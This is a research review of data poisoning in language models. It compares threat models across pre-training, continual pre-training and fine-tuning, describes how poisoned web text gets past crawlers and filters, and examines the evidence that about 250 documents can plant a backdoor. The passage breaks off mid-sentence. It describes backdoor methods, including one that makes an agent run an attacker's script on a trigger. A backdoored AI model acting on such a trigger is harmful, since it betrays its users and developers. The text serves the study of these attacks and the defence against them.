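# Testing data poisoning of language models: pre-training, continual pre-training and fine-tuning as different threat models

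## Training stages, poisoning attacks and threat models

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants samples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The idea is older than large language models, and early targets included spam filters and recommendation systems. It matters more now because developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from web pages that strangers wrote. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) noted in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can put corrupted data on the web and wait for a bot to collect it.

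Training a large model takes weeks and costs millions of dollars, so researchers who want to measure the danger of data poisoning often run cheaper experiments. Suppose a team downloads a finished model and trains it on partly poisoned text for a few hundred more steps, where each step updates the model's weights using one batch of text. The model shows the planted behaviour, and the team concludes that anyone who posts on the web can corrupt the next large model.

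The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because it differed from a real web attack in four ways. The team put its samples straight into the training data, while text posted on the web has to get past a crawler and a series of filters. The team also started from a finished model, whereas the next large model will start from random weights. It packed the poison into a few hundred steps at the very end of training, but a web page would land somewhere among trillions of other tokens. Finally, it stopped training there, and a real developer would continue on clean data before releasing the model. The conclusion may still be true, but each of these differences could change the result, and the team has not measured the effect of any of them.

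### The stages of training

Most leading companies do not publish their training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the data and settings for every stage of a recent family of open models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, in the version that reasons before it answers, the main figures are these:

| Stage | Data | Main sources | Learning rate | What follows |
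|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%) | Peak 3 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Every stage below |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Synthetic text, selected web pages, code | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, falling to zero | Long-context extension, post-training |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | Long documents, midtraining data | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, falling to zero | Post-training |
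| Supervised fine-tuning | 45 billion tokens | Collected prompts with answers from other models | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Preference training, reinforcement learning |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of answers | Answers from a strong and a weak model | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Prompts only; the model writes the answers | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Release |

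More than one laboratory uses this order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same stages for an open model trained on AMD chips.

Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token. In Olmo 3 it accounts for over 90% of all computation. The web pages come from Common Crawl, a free public archive, so most of the people who supply data for this stage have no connection to the developer. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, climbs for the first 2,000 steps and then declines slowly over the rest of the run. At about 4.2 million tokens a batch, the run takes about 1.4 million steps, so a typical cheap experiment of 300 steps would cover about one five-thousandth of it.

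Experimenters who do train from scratch rarely train for this long. They usually aim for the compute-optimal amount, about 20 tokens per model parameter, which gets close to the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. This amount is also called Chinchilla-optimal, after the DeepMind model behind the rule. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it is 140 billion tokens. The Olmo team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on 42 times as much, and its 32-billion-parameter model on nearly nine times the compute-optimal amount for that size, because a small model with long training takes less computation to run than a large one with short training. A poisoning study that uses the compute-optimal amount therefore trains its model on far less clean text than a developer would use at the same size.

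Midtraining is a late phase of pre-training that still uses next-token prediction but gives more weight to selected, higher-quality data. In Olmo 3's midtraining, web pages fall to about 27% of the tokens, and more than half of the text is synthetic: mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs and reasoning traces that other models wrote or rewrote. The size of this stage varies by developer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pre-training, then 3.2 trillion in midtraining and long-context work. These later stages used 40% as many tokens as pre-training, compared with 2.5% for the smaller Olmo 3 model. A result about midtraining at one of these sizes may not hold at the other.

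Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of the wanted behaviour. In preference training, the model then learns to favour the better of two answers, and in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them. Developers choose this data more carefully than web text, but outsiders still contribute to it. Some of the Olmo 3 prompts, for example, come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT. The updates are also much smaller than in pre-training. Olmo 3's learning rate for preference training is nearly 4,000 times lower than its pre-training peak, which is some reason to doubt that this step alone would erase much of what the model learned earlier.

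Continual pre-training can follow these stages or run alongside them. A developer takes a finished model and runs further next-token training on new text, because facts or software have changed or a new field needs coverage. *When to Review* (2026) gives these reasons and says that the updates are cheaper than training from scratch, but that their main drawback is that they can erase what the model learned earlier. The new text may be a later web crawl or a specialised collection. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a team that made a Japanese model by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Japanese and English text.

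A normal run ends with the learning rate close to its floor, so the developer has to raise it again to continue training. A common recipe, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) credits to Ibrahim and colleagues, combines this "rewarming" with replay of a small amount of old data. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) give one example of update size in *TiC-LM*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on one month of Common Crawl, then updated them with each of the 113 monthly releases that followed. In the smaller of their two budgets, the first month received 110 billion tokens and each later month about 1 billion. With replay and a peak learning rate that dropped from round to round, they came close to the quality of retraining from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation. They did no instruction tuning afterwards, but a company that updates an assistant may well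 repeat some post-training, which could make a large difference to whether poison in the update still works.

Resumed pre-training is easy to confuse with continual pre-training because both continue training from saved weights. In resumed pre-training, the weights come from the middle of an unfinished run, and the experimenter continues the original schedule from there to use less compute than the whole run would need.

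### Poisoned samples, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned sample is a document or training example that the attacker wrote or altered. Poisoned samples can give a model a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an attacker might publish pages in which the phrase "seven teal umbrellas" always leads into a pancake recipe. A model trained on those pages has a backdoor if it answers a question about train times with a pancake recipe when the question contains the phrase, and answers normally otherwise.

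Other attacks need no trigger. Some target one subject, such as the opening hours of a particular museum. Untargeted attacks make the model worse across a wide range of inputs. Goldblum and colleagues describe an old untargeted attack on the SpamBayes email filter. The attacker fills spam messages with words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to score legitimate mail as junk.

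Studies of language model poisoning have focused on backdoors, partly because they are harder to notice. The usual benchmarks don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can still score normally on them.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The three usual measures are easiest to see in an experiment from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), in which a planted backdoor makes a model switch from English to German.

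- Attack success rate is the share of tests with the trigger in which the model switches.
- Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which it does not switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of tests with a similar but wrong trigger in which it does not switch.

An attacker wants high scores on all three metrics, because a high attack success rate alone doesn't make an attack useful. A model that answers everything in German has an attack success rate of 100% but a clean accuracy of zero, and users would quickly notice. Near-trigger accuracy shows whether the model also reacts to inputs that resemble the trigger, for example by giving the pancake recipe for seven green umbrellas. Clean accuracy here measures only whether the planted behaviour is absent when it should be, so a separate benchmark is needed to test whether the model still performs its normal tasks well.

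Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if any attempt shows the planted behaviour. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable, but it produces high success rates. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the rate over 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. They also tested the triggered prompts on models trained without poisoned data, which never produced the planted behaviour. Without this control, a reader could not tell whether a backdoor caused the behaviour or the model would have done it anyway.

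Some behaviours do not fit the three measures. For a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, Souly and colleagues compare perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, with and without the trigger. They count the attack as successful if the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, and can and cannot change. Hu and colleagues give an unusually explicit one. Their attacker can only add documents to the pre-training corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens. The attacker wants an agent working at a command line to download and run the attacker's script whenever it encounters the trigger.

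Work on image classifiers gives a reason to distinguish attackers by the training stage they can reach. In feature collision attacks, the attacker alters pictures so that a pre-trained network represents them almost as it represents the target picture. Goldblum and colleagues report that these attacks work best when the victim fine-tunes a pre-trained network. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no such network to exploit in advance, and other methods work better.

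The number of samples an attacker can plant can be stated as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned samples the model sees, or as a poison rate, their share of the data. A rate must specify whether it refers to tokens or documents. The choice between a count and a rate affects how alarming a result looks. A rate of 0.1% of tokens is 100 million tokens in the corpus that Hu and colleagues used and almost 6 billion in Olmo 3's. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish at every model size they tried.

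An outside attacker cannot see the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. For the poison that imitates conversations, Hu and colleagues therefore used 32 public templates and left out the one their own models would use, since including it would have simulated an attacker with inside knowledge.

Poisoned text from the web should be scattered through a training run, but an experimenter may bunch it together for convenience. Souly and colleagues varied how tightly the poison was bunched in resumed training runs of Pythia, an older open model. When they packed more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total to work. They guess that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this further.

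Testing a poisoned model without the clean training that would normally follow can overstate or understate the attack. In the Pythia runs, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 further clean steps, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been inserted. In the models of Hu and colleagues, attack success was low straight after pre-training and rose after clean supervised fine-tuning. Testing only after pre-training would have made the attack look weak, because the models did not learn the conversation format used in the test until fine-tuning.

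Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching as the planted behaviours in part because both can be measured during pre-training, without fine-tuning. Few real attackers would want either one. Souly and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent in one specific setting, needs more poisoned samples.

A faithful test reproduces every part of the threat model that could change the result. Researchers can safely simplify a part only when there is evidence that it makes no difference. But full-scale tests are too expensive to repeat for every poison count and trigger. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors for about 56 days, which comes to roughly $2.75 million at the price Ettinger and colleagues assume. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an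 end-to-end attack, since they did not follow their backdoors through realistic post-training.

Hu and colleagues come closer. They scaled the models down to between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and the corpus to 100 billion tokens, but they trained from scratch. They then ran clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in order, and measured the attack's effect after each stage. They did not include midtraining. They also inserted the poison directly into FineWeb, an already filtered web corpus, so they did not test whether a crawler would have collected the poisoned documents or a filter would have let them through.

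## How poisoned text gets into each stage's data

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Souly and colleagues, for example, mixed their poisoned documents straight into the corpus. This is a reasonable way to study what poison does to a model, but it assumes that the attacker has already got the text in. The AI company Anthropic, which ran that study with two British institutes, wrote in its summary of the results that access to the training data was already the main limit on attackers, more than the number of samples they could insert, since someone who could guarantee a place for one poisoned page could always make the page longer.

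To build the Olmo 3 corpus, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rules about spam, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, left 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion, about one in 80 of the original documents, ended up in the final mix. Many of the discarded documents were extra copies of pages that stayed in, so a page that exists only once has a better than one-in-80 chance of inclusion. A test that inserts its samples directly into the training data skips these steps. In effect, it sets to 1 the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text planted on the web ends up in the final training corpus.

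### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a large body of research simply assumed an attacker could change the training data. They found two ways an outsider could do so.

One attack exploits datasets of captioned images that maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset after that. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used dataset, for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic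 hashes, which let users check that an image has not changed.

This attack matters less for language models because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can't change the copies already in the archive. They can publish new text on the domain, but that text has to be crawled and pass the filters like any other page.

The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of all its articles. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues used public edit records to estimate how well an attacker could predict when the snapshot copies each article, and how often an edit would last until then. They concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For ethical reasons, they made no edits to test this. They used cautious assumptions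 about timing and allowed one attempt per article, but left out rate limits and bans, which they expected would keep a real attacker below 6.5%.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the 6.5% estimate by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data for the original OLMo model, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. This calculation treats 6.5% as a share of tokens, but the original estimate counted articles. The two shares are equal only if the vulnerable articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all of their text, so 0.27% is best read as an upper limit.

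The estimate is also out of date for newer models. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's pre-training tokens, so the same multiplication gives about 0.003%. That would still be about 275,000 articles, far more than the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. The date of the snapshot matters more. Ettinger and colleagues used one from March 2023, so it can't contain later edits.

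### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a small and unusual part of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who owns no website and posts comments on other people's pages. It splits the probability that a comment enters the training data into three factors: the chance that a page accepts the comment, that the comment then appears in the text extracted from the page, and that the page passes the filters.

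| Step | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | Search for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 | 3.4% |
| The comment reaches the extracted text | Replace real comments with planted ones in saved copies of the pages, then run the extraction program used for Olmo 3 | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | Apply Olmo 3's general rules (28.8% pass), then its English-language filters (40.4%), then its quality filter (47.1%) | 5.5% |

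The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match the three factors. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that number.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would need about 6,300 successful posts. The 3.4% is probably too high, since it includes pages that have comments but wouldn't accept one from a stranger. In a separate count by comment platform, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) let people post without an account. That count must come from a different sample, because it has more pages with comments than the first sample has pages in total. If the same proportion applies to the first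 sample, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempted pages rises to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would reduce the probability further. This first factor is the least certain of the three because Graf and colleagues, to avoid harming anyone, posted only on test sites that they ran themselves.

They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison is a little misleading because the 0.13% is a chance per attempted page, and is a share of Common Crawl only if the attacker tries every page in the archive.

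The filter results are more solid, but only for this one set of filters. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted ones. They score a page as a whole, and a short comment barely changes the score. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. Whether a page passed seems to have depended mostly on the rest of the page.

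The effect of deduplication is harder to judge. Graf and colleagues' filter for duplicate documents changed nothing, but they ran it only on their sample. The Olmo team removed exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages across the whole corpus. An attacker who posts similar comments on thousands of pages might lose many of them at that scale. But the comments may be too short to be caught as repeated passages, and among near-copies of a page the Olmo team kept the most recent, which would favour a version with a newly added comment. To settle this, a test that plants similar text many times needs to run deduplication on the full corpus.

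Advertisements show why each step needs its own test. An advertiser can also put text on other people's pages, but for ads from automated networks the inclusion probability is practically zero, however many the attacker buys. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text ads. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the ad loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots filled, but usually inside a frame that keeps the ad separate from the page's own text. The few slots with readable text held Google's automatic suggestions or stray code, and nothing an advertiser had written. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes as part of the page.

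### Generated text in real crawls

Some website owners already feed bad text to AI crawlers on purpose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of several tools made for this. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026. All came from three of the eight web addresses they checked, and the tools' developers ran those three.

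They then looked for the same material in FineWeb, the filtered corpus that Hu and colleagues used. Two of the 2025 crawls behind FineWeb had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of these was in the released corpus. That fits a simulation in which 3% of the archived Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's filters. One page is weak evidence, and Nepenthes is designed to waste crawlers' time rather than to plant a behaviour in a model. But the page did get from a live website into a public training corpus, which Graf and colleagues could only simulate.

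The 0.13% estimate relies on a single set of filters, which is risky because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found that survival rates vary widely between sets. Of Poison Fountain's text, 50.8% passed the filters of C4, an older web corpus, 13.0% passed FineWeb's, and 0.1% passed those of DCLM-baseline, a more selective corpus. Survival also depended on page layout. A single formatting change to one set of generated pages cut their survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 92% to 16%.

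Poisoned code got through filtering far more easily. Poison Fountain's code passed a public set of code filters 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code, even though the researchers found errors in two-thirds of the samples they checked by hand. The filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it is correct. This result covers only filtering and assumes that someone has already put the poisoned code in a public repository.

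### Rewriting, and the 250-document threshold

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. The 0.13% estimate leaves this step out, but Graf and colleagues tested it separately. They used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages that had passed the filters, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. They tested four kinds of attack, with between 257 and 310 pages for each.

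The gibberish survived rewriting in only 1.2% of the pages, while claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%. In a third attack, which paired a trigger with harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of the pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. Losing the trigger weakens a backdoor, because the model has to learn the link between the trigger and the harmful answers. Rewriting therefore seems to defend much better against backdoors than against planted claims that need no trigger. It would help less if the developer also trained on the original pages.

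The 250-document threshold may not apply to planted comments, because Souly and colleagues used much longer documents. Graf and colleagues combine the threshold with the inclusion estimate to conclude that 190,000 attempted comments could plant a backdoor. The documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and each began with a short passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus, which would take more than 6 million attempts. If only the number of documents matters, 250 comments might be enough. Neither study tested comment-length backdoors, so it isn't clear which estimate is closer.

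The content differs as well. Graf and colleagues measured how often fluent questions and answers survived. Hundreds of random tokens would probably lower a page's language and quality scores, so the 5.5% pass rate may not apply to them, and rewriting would remove almost all of the random tokens that got through. Fluent claims do survive, but nobody has shown that 250 of them change a model. When Graf and colleagues trained their own models on planted brand preferences, the smallest dose they tried was 0.001% of tokens, or about 10,000 comments for their largest model.

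The two results therefore do not yet demonstrate a single attack. Testing them together would require planting comment-length poison in ordinary pages, running the full set of filters (with rewriting, if the developer uses it), and training a model on the remaining text.

### Access to later stages

For continual pre-training, an attacker's access depends on where the new text comes from. If a developer updates a model with each new release of Common Crawl, the evidence on comments and generated pages is at least partly relevant. Each of the three sources that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in the archive appeared in two or more monthly releases, so a developer who used those releases would have had the text in its raw data. The developer might still filter a small update more strictly than a corpus of trillions of tokens. A specialised collection, such as medical papers or software manuals,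 has different contributors and different checks, so a rate measured on web comments is weak evidence about it.

There seems to be no published estimate of how easily poisoned text gets into the training data for either kind of update, or for midtraining. Poisoning experiments at these stages assume the attacker can add text to that data, even when they carefully measure the effect on the model.

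Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could reach fine-tuning data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider it less practical than poisoning the web, because companies often check and curate this data by hand. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, because organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for their examples, which are hard to vet. Both positions are plausible and may describe different developers, but neither is based on measurements. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a possible route for an attacker, but acknowledge that the feasibility of this route is less well studied.

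Some papers specify the access they assume. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker contributes a limited number of examples to a crowdsourced dataset to make the finished model reveal other people's contributions. The attacker knows the general subject, such as mathematics or code, but has not seen the model or the other examples. This setup leaves open how many such contributions a real project would accept. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 models, inserts a small number of crafted instructions and answers into an otherwise clean training set. Researchers can use it to compare the effects of different attacks, but not to estimate how likely the poisoned examples are to get into a real training set.

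User feedback is another possible route. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) treats it as a way to insert unauthorised knowledge into a model that then serves all users. The practical risk depends on how much feedback a company trains on and how it screens that feedback. Outsiders usually can't see either.

Public datasets are easier to inspect, and how they were built can change what an attacker is able to do. Outsiders wrote Olmo 3's WildChat prompts, but other models wrote the answers. An outsider could therefore have planted a question containing a trigger, but not chosen the response. A test that inserts complete question-and-answer pairs gives the attacker more control than this, and more closely matches a contractor who writes both. Far fewer people are in that position than can post a comment on the web, but their examples go through many fewer steps before they reach the model.

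## Number of poisoned samples, share of the data and dataset size

An attacker who gets text past the crawler and the filters still has to plant enough of it to change the model. If success depends on the poison rate, meaning the poisoned share of the data, doubling the corpus also doubles the number of documents the attacker must plant. If it depends on the poison count, the extra text gives no protection, and a bigger crawl offers more places to plant the same number of documents. Early studies usually reported only a rate, so readers could not tell which case applied.

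### Image classifiers at a constant 1%

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether a percentage is enough to describe how much data an attacker can poison. They reran four published attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The attacker could always alter 1% of the training pictures, but the training set grew from 500 pictures with 5 poisons to all 50,000 with 500. If the percentage were an adequate measure, each attack would have worked about equally well at every size.

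| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

The convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target picture with poisons in the network's internal representation, lost most of its effectiveness. The clean-label backdoor, which adds a small patch to correctly labelled pictures, went from almost never working to almost always working. Part of that rise may have little to do with the poison, because this was the only one of the four attacks in which the victim network was trained from scratch, and a network trained that way on a few hundred pictures learns very little. In a separate measurement, ResNet-18, a common network, reached about 60% accuracy when trained on 2,500 pictures and 95% when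 trained on all 50,000.

A fixed count would not have made the results comparable either. The appendix includes tests with 250 poisons at two dataset sizes. Feature collision succeeded 93% of the time with a dataset of 2,500 pictures and 14% of the time with 25,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 49% to 2%. These attacks alter pictures from a single class, and the smaller dataset had 250 pictures per class, so the attacker had poisoned every example of that class. The drop is therefore hard to attribute to dilution alone, but it still shows that 250 poisons do not have the same effect in every dataset.

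Changes to the training set-up mattered just as much. The convex polytope attack succeeded 88% of the time under conditions close to those of its original paper. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the victim with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for image models at the time, and randomly flipped and cropped the images, success fell to 19% according to the main text, or 12% according to an appendix table. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of the older type of network in the original test. The poison budget stayed the same in both comparisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the percentage of poisoned data is not a useful measure for comparing attacks, and built a benchmark that fixes the dataset size, the number of poisons and the training procedure.

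These percentages are weak evidence about language models, because the attacks make small changes to existing pictures and the victim models train on the same pictures dozens of times. But the general problem is the same, since language model studies also differ in dataset size and often report the amount of poisoned data as a share of the total.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Zhang, Rando and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the pre-training data. Souly and colleagues instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents, planting 100, 250 or 500 at random positions in the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the compute-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets from 6 billion to 260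 billion tokens. They trained each combination with all three poison counts and three random seeds per count, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each model continued 300 openings of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and the test was whether the trigger raised the perplexity of its output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and amount of clean data tested, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor also appeared after the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500. By then, the largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model trained on its compute-optimal amount.

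Of the three numbers of poisoned samples tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, so the true threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

The table compares 250 of these documents, which total 420,000 tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens. The last row extends the calculation to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a size at which nobody has run the experiment.

| Corpus | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
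|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 40 billion (2-billion model) | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 140 billion (7-billion model) | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 260 billion (13-billion model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

A 0.1% poisoning rate means 260 million poisoned tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, about 620 times as many as the attack needed, and 10 billion for a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. This difference largely determines whether an outsider could carry out the attack. Even if long documents got in as easily as comments, an outsider would need about 120 million attempts to insert the 155,000 documents that a 0.1% rate implies for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 190,000 attempts to insert 250.

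### Separating model size from dataset size

In the main series, the model and the dataset grow together, so the number of poisoned samples an attack needs might look constant only because two effects roughly cancel. More clean text might dilute the poison, while a larger model might learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues themselves suggest that greater model size may help the attacker and offset a small effect of the extra clean data. Separate evidence that model size helps the attacker comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens and found that the larger models were easier to backdoor.

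Only the half-data and double-data runs vary the amount of clean text alone, from 6 to 24 billion tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and from 20 to 80 billion for the 2-billion-parameter one. They are the most informative runs in the study for deciding whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. At the same model size, an attack with a lower share worked while one with a higher share failed, which is the opposite of what a rule based on share alone would predict. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents among 20 billion tokens (0.00084% of the data) failed, while 250 among 80 billion tokens (0.0005%) worked.

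This evidence is limited because the clean data varied only by a factor of four and never exceeded twice the compute-optimal amount. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on 42 times the compute-optimal amount, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times the compute-optimal amount. These models have far more clean data relative to their size. If the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant only when the model and the clean data grow together, it should not stay constant for models like these.

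Research on memorisation gives some reason to expect that. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pre-training data, with up to 256 copies of each. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, in every combination, to separate the effects of model size and corpus size. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly all the tests. It also memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model did from the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues concluded that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus.

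They also found that models forget inserted text when they stop seeing it. This may explain the dilution, since the copies lie further apart in a larger corpus. With 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, the average gap is about a billion tokens. With the same number in 10 trillion tokens, it would be 40 billion.

It is unclear how much of this applies to backdoors. The dilution in the 8-billion-parameter model appeared between roughly 0.7 and 3.7 times the compute-optimal amount, but the gibberish backdoor showed no dilution in a similar range. The difference may lie in what the model has to learn, though this is a guess. A memorised biography consists of many separate details, while the model only has to learn a single crude rule from all 250 poisoned documents, about a string that clean text almost never contains. That would favour the attacker even in long training runs.

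The missing experiment would train a 600-million-parameter model on 42 times its compute-optimal amount of data, or about 500 billion tokens. It would show whether 250 poisoned documents still work when the ratio of text to model size resembles that of a production model. Training computation grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so this run would use about one-eleventh of the computation of a single 13-billion-parameter run.

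Theory does not yet settle the question. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a very small classifier that sorts random points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a chosen direction (the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. If the classifier can only learn a straight-line rule, the attack's success depends on πα², so cutting π to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong for the same success. If the classifier can also adapt an internal feature to the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, and the trigger only has to be about 3.2 times as strong. In their experiments on small image datasets, attacks on networks that learn their own features also worked with weaker triggers.

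Seddik and Seddik describe this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count of poisoned samples. It explains how a backdoor could survive at surprisingly low poisoning rates. But their equations include the poisoned fraction and not the dataset size, so under their theory a lower fraction can never work better than a higher one if the trigger is unchanged. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, a lower fraction did work better, so something the theory leaves out must also matter, perhaps the number of separate updates on poisoned text.

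The other large gap is that Souly and colleagues planted only one kind of backdoor, gibberish, in models trained from scratch. Subtler backdoors may need more than 250 documents. In fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the count mattered more than the share, but its backdoor, a hidden tool call, never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Another attack could therefore need a very different number of samples and still depend on the count. No study has tested either possibility in pre-training by planting a backdoor other than gibberish in models trained from scratch on increasing amounts of clean data.

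### Loss of general quality follows the rate

Some attackers may only want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured such damage in five models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Their poison resembled that of the backdoor studies, with a rare trigger followed by random text or a switch from English to French, but they scored the models on clean text without the trigger. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule.

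Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity,

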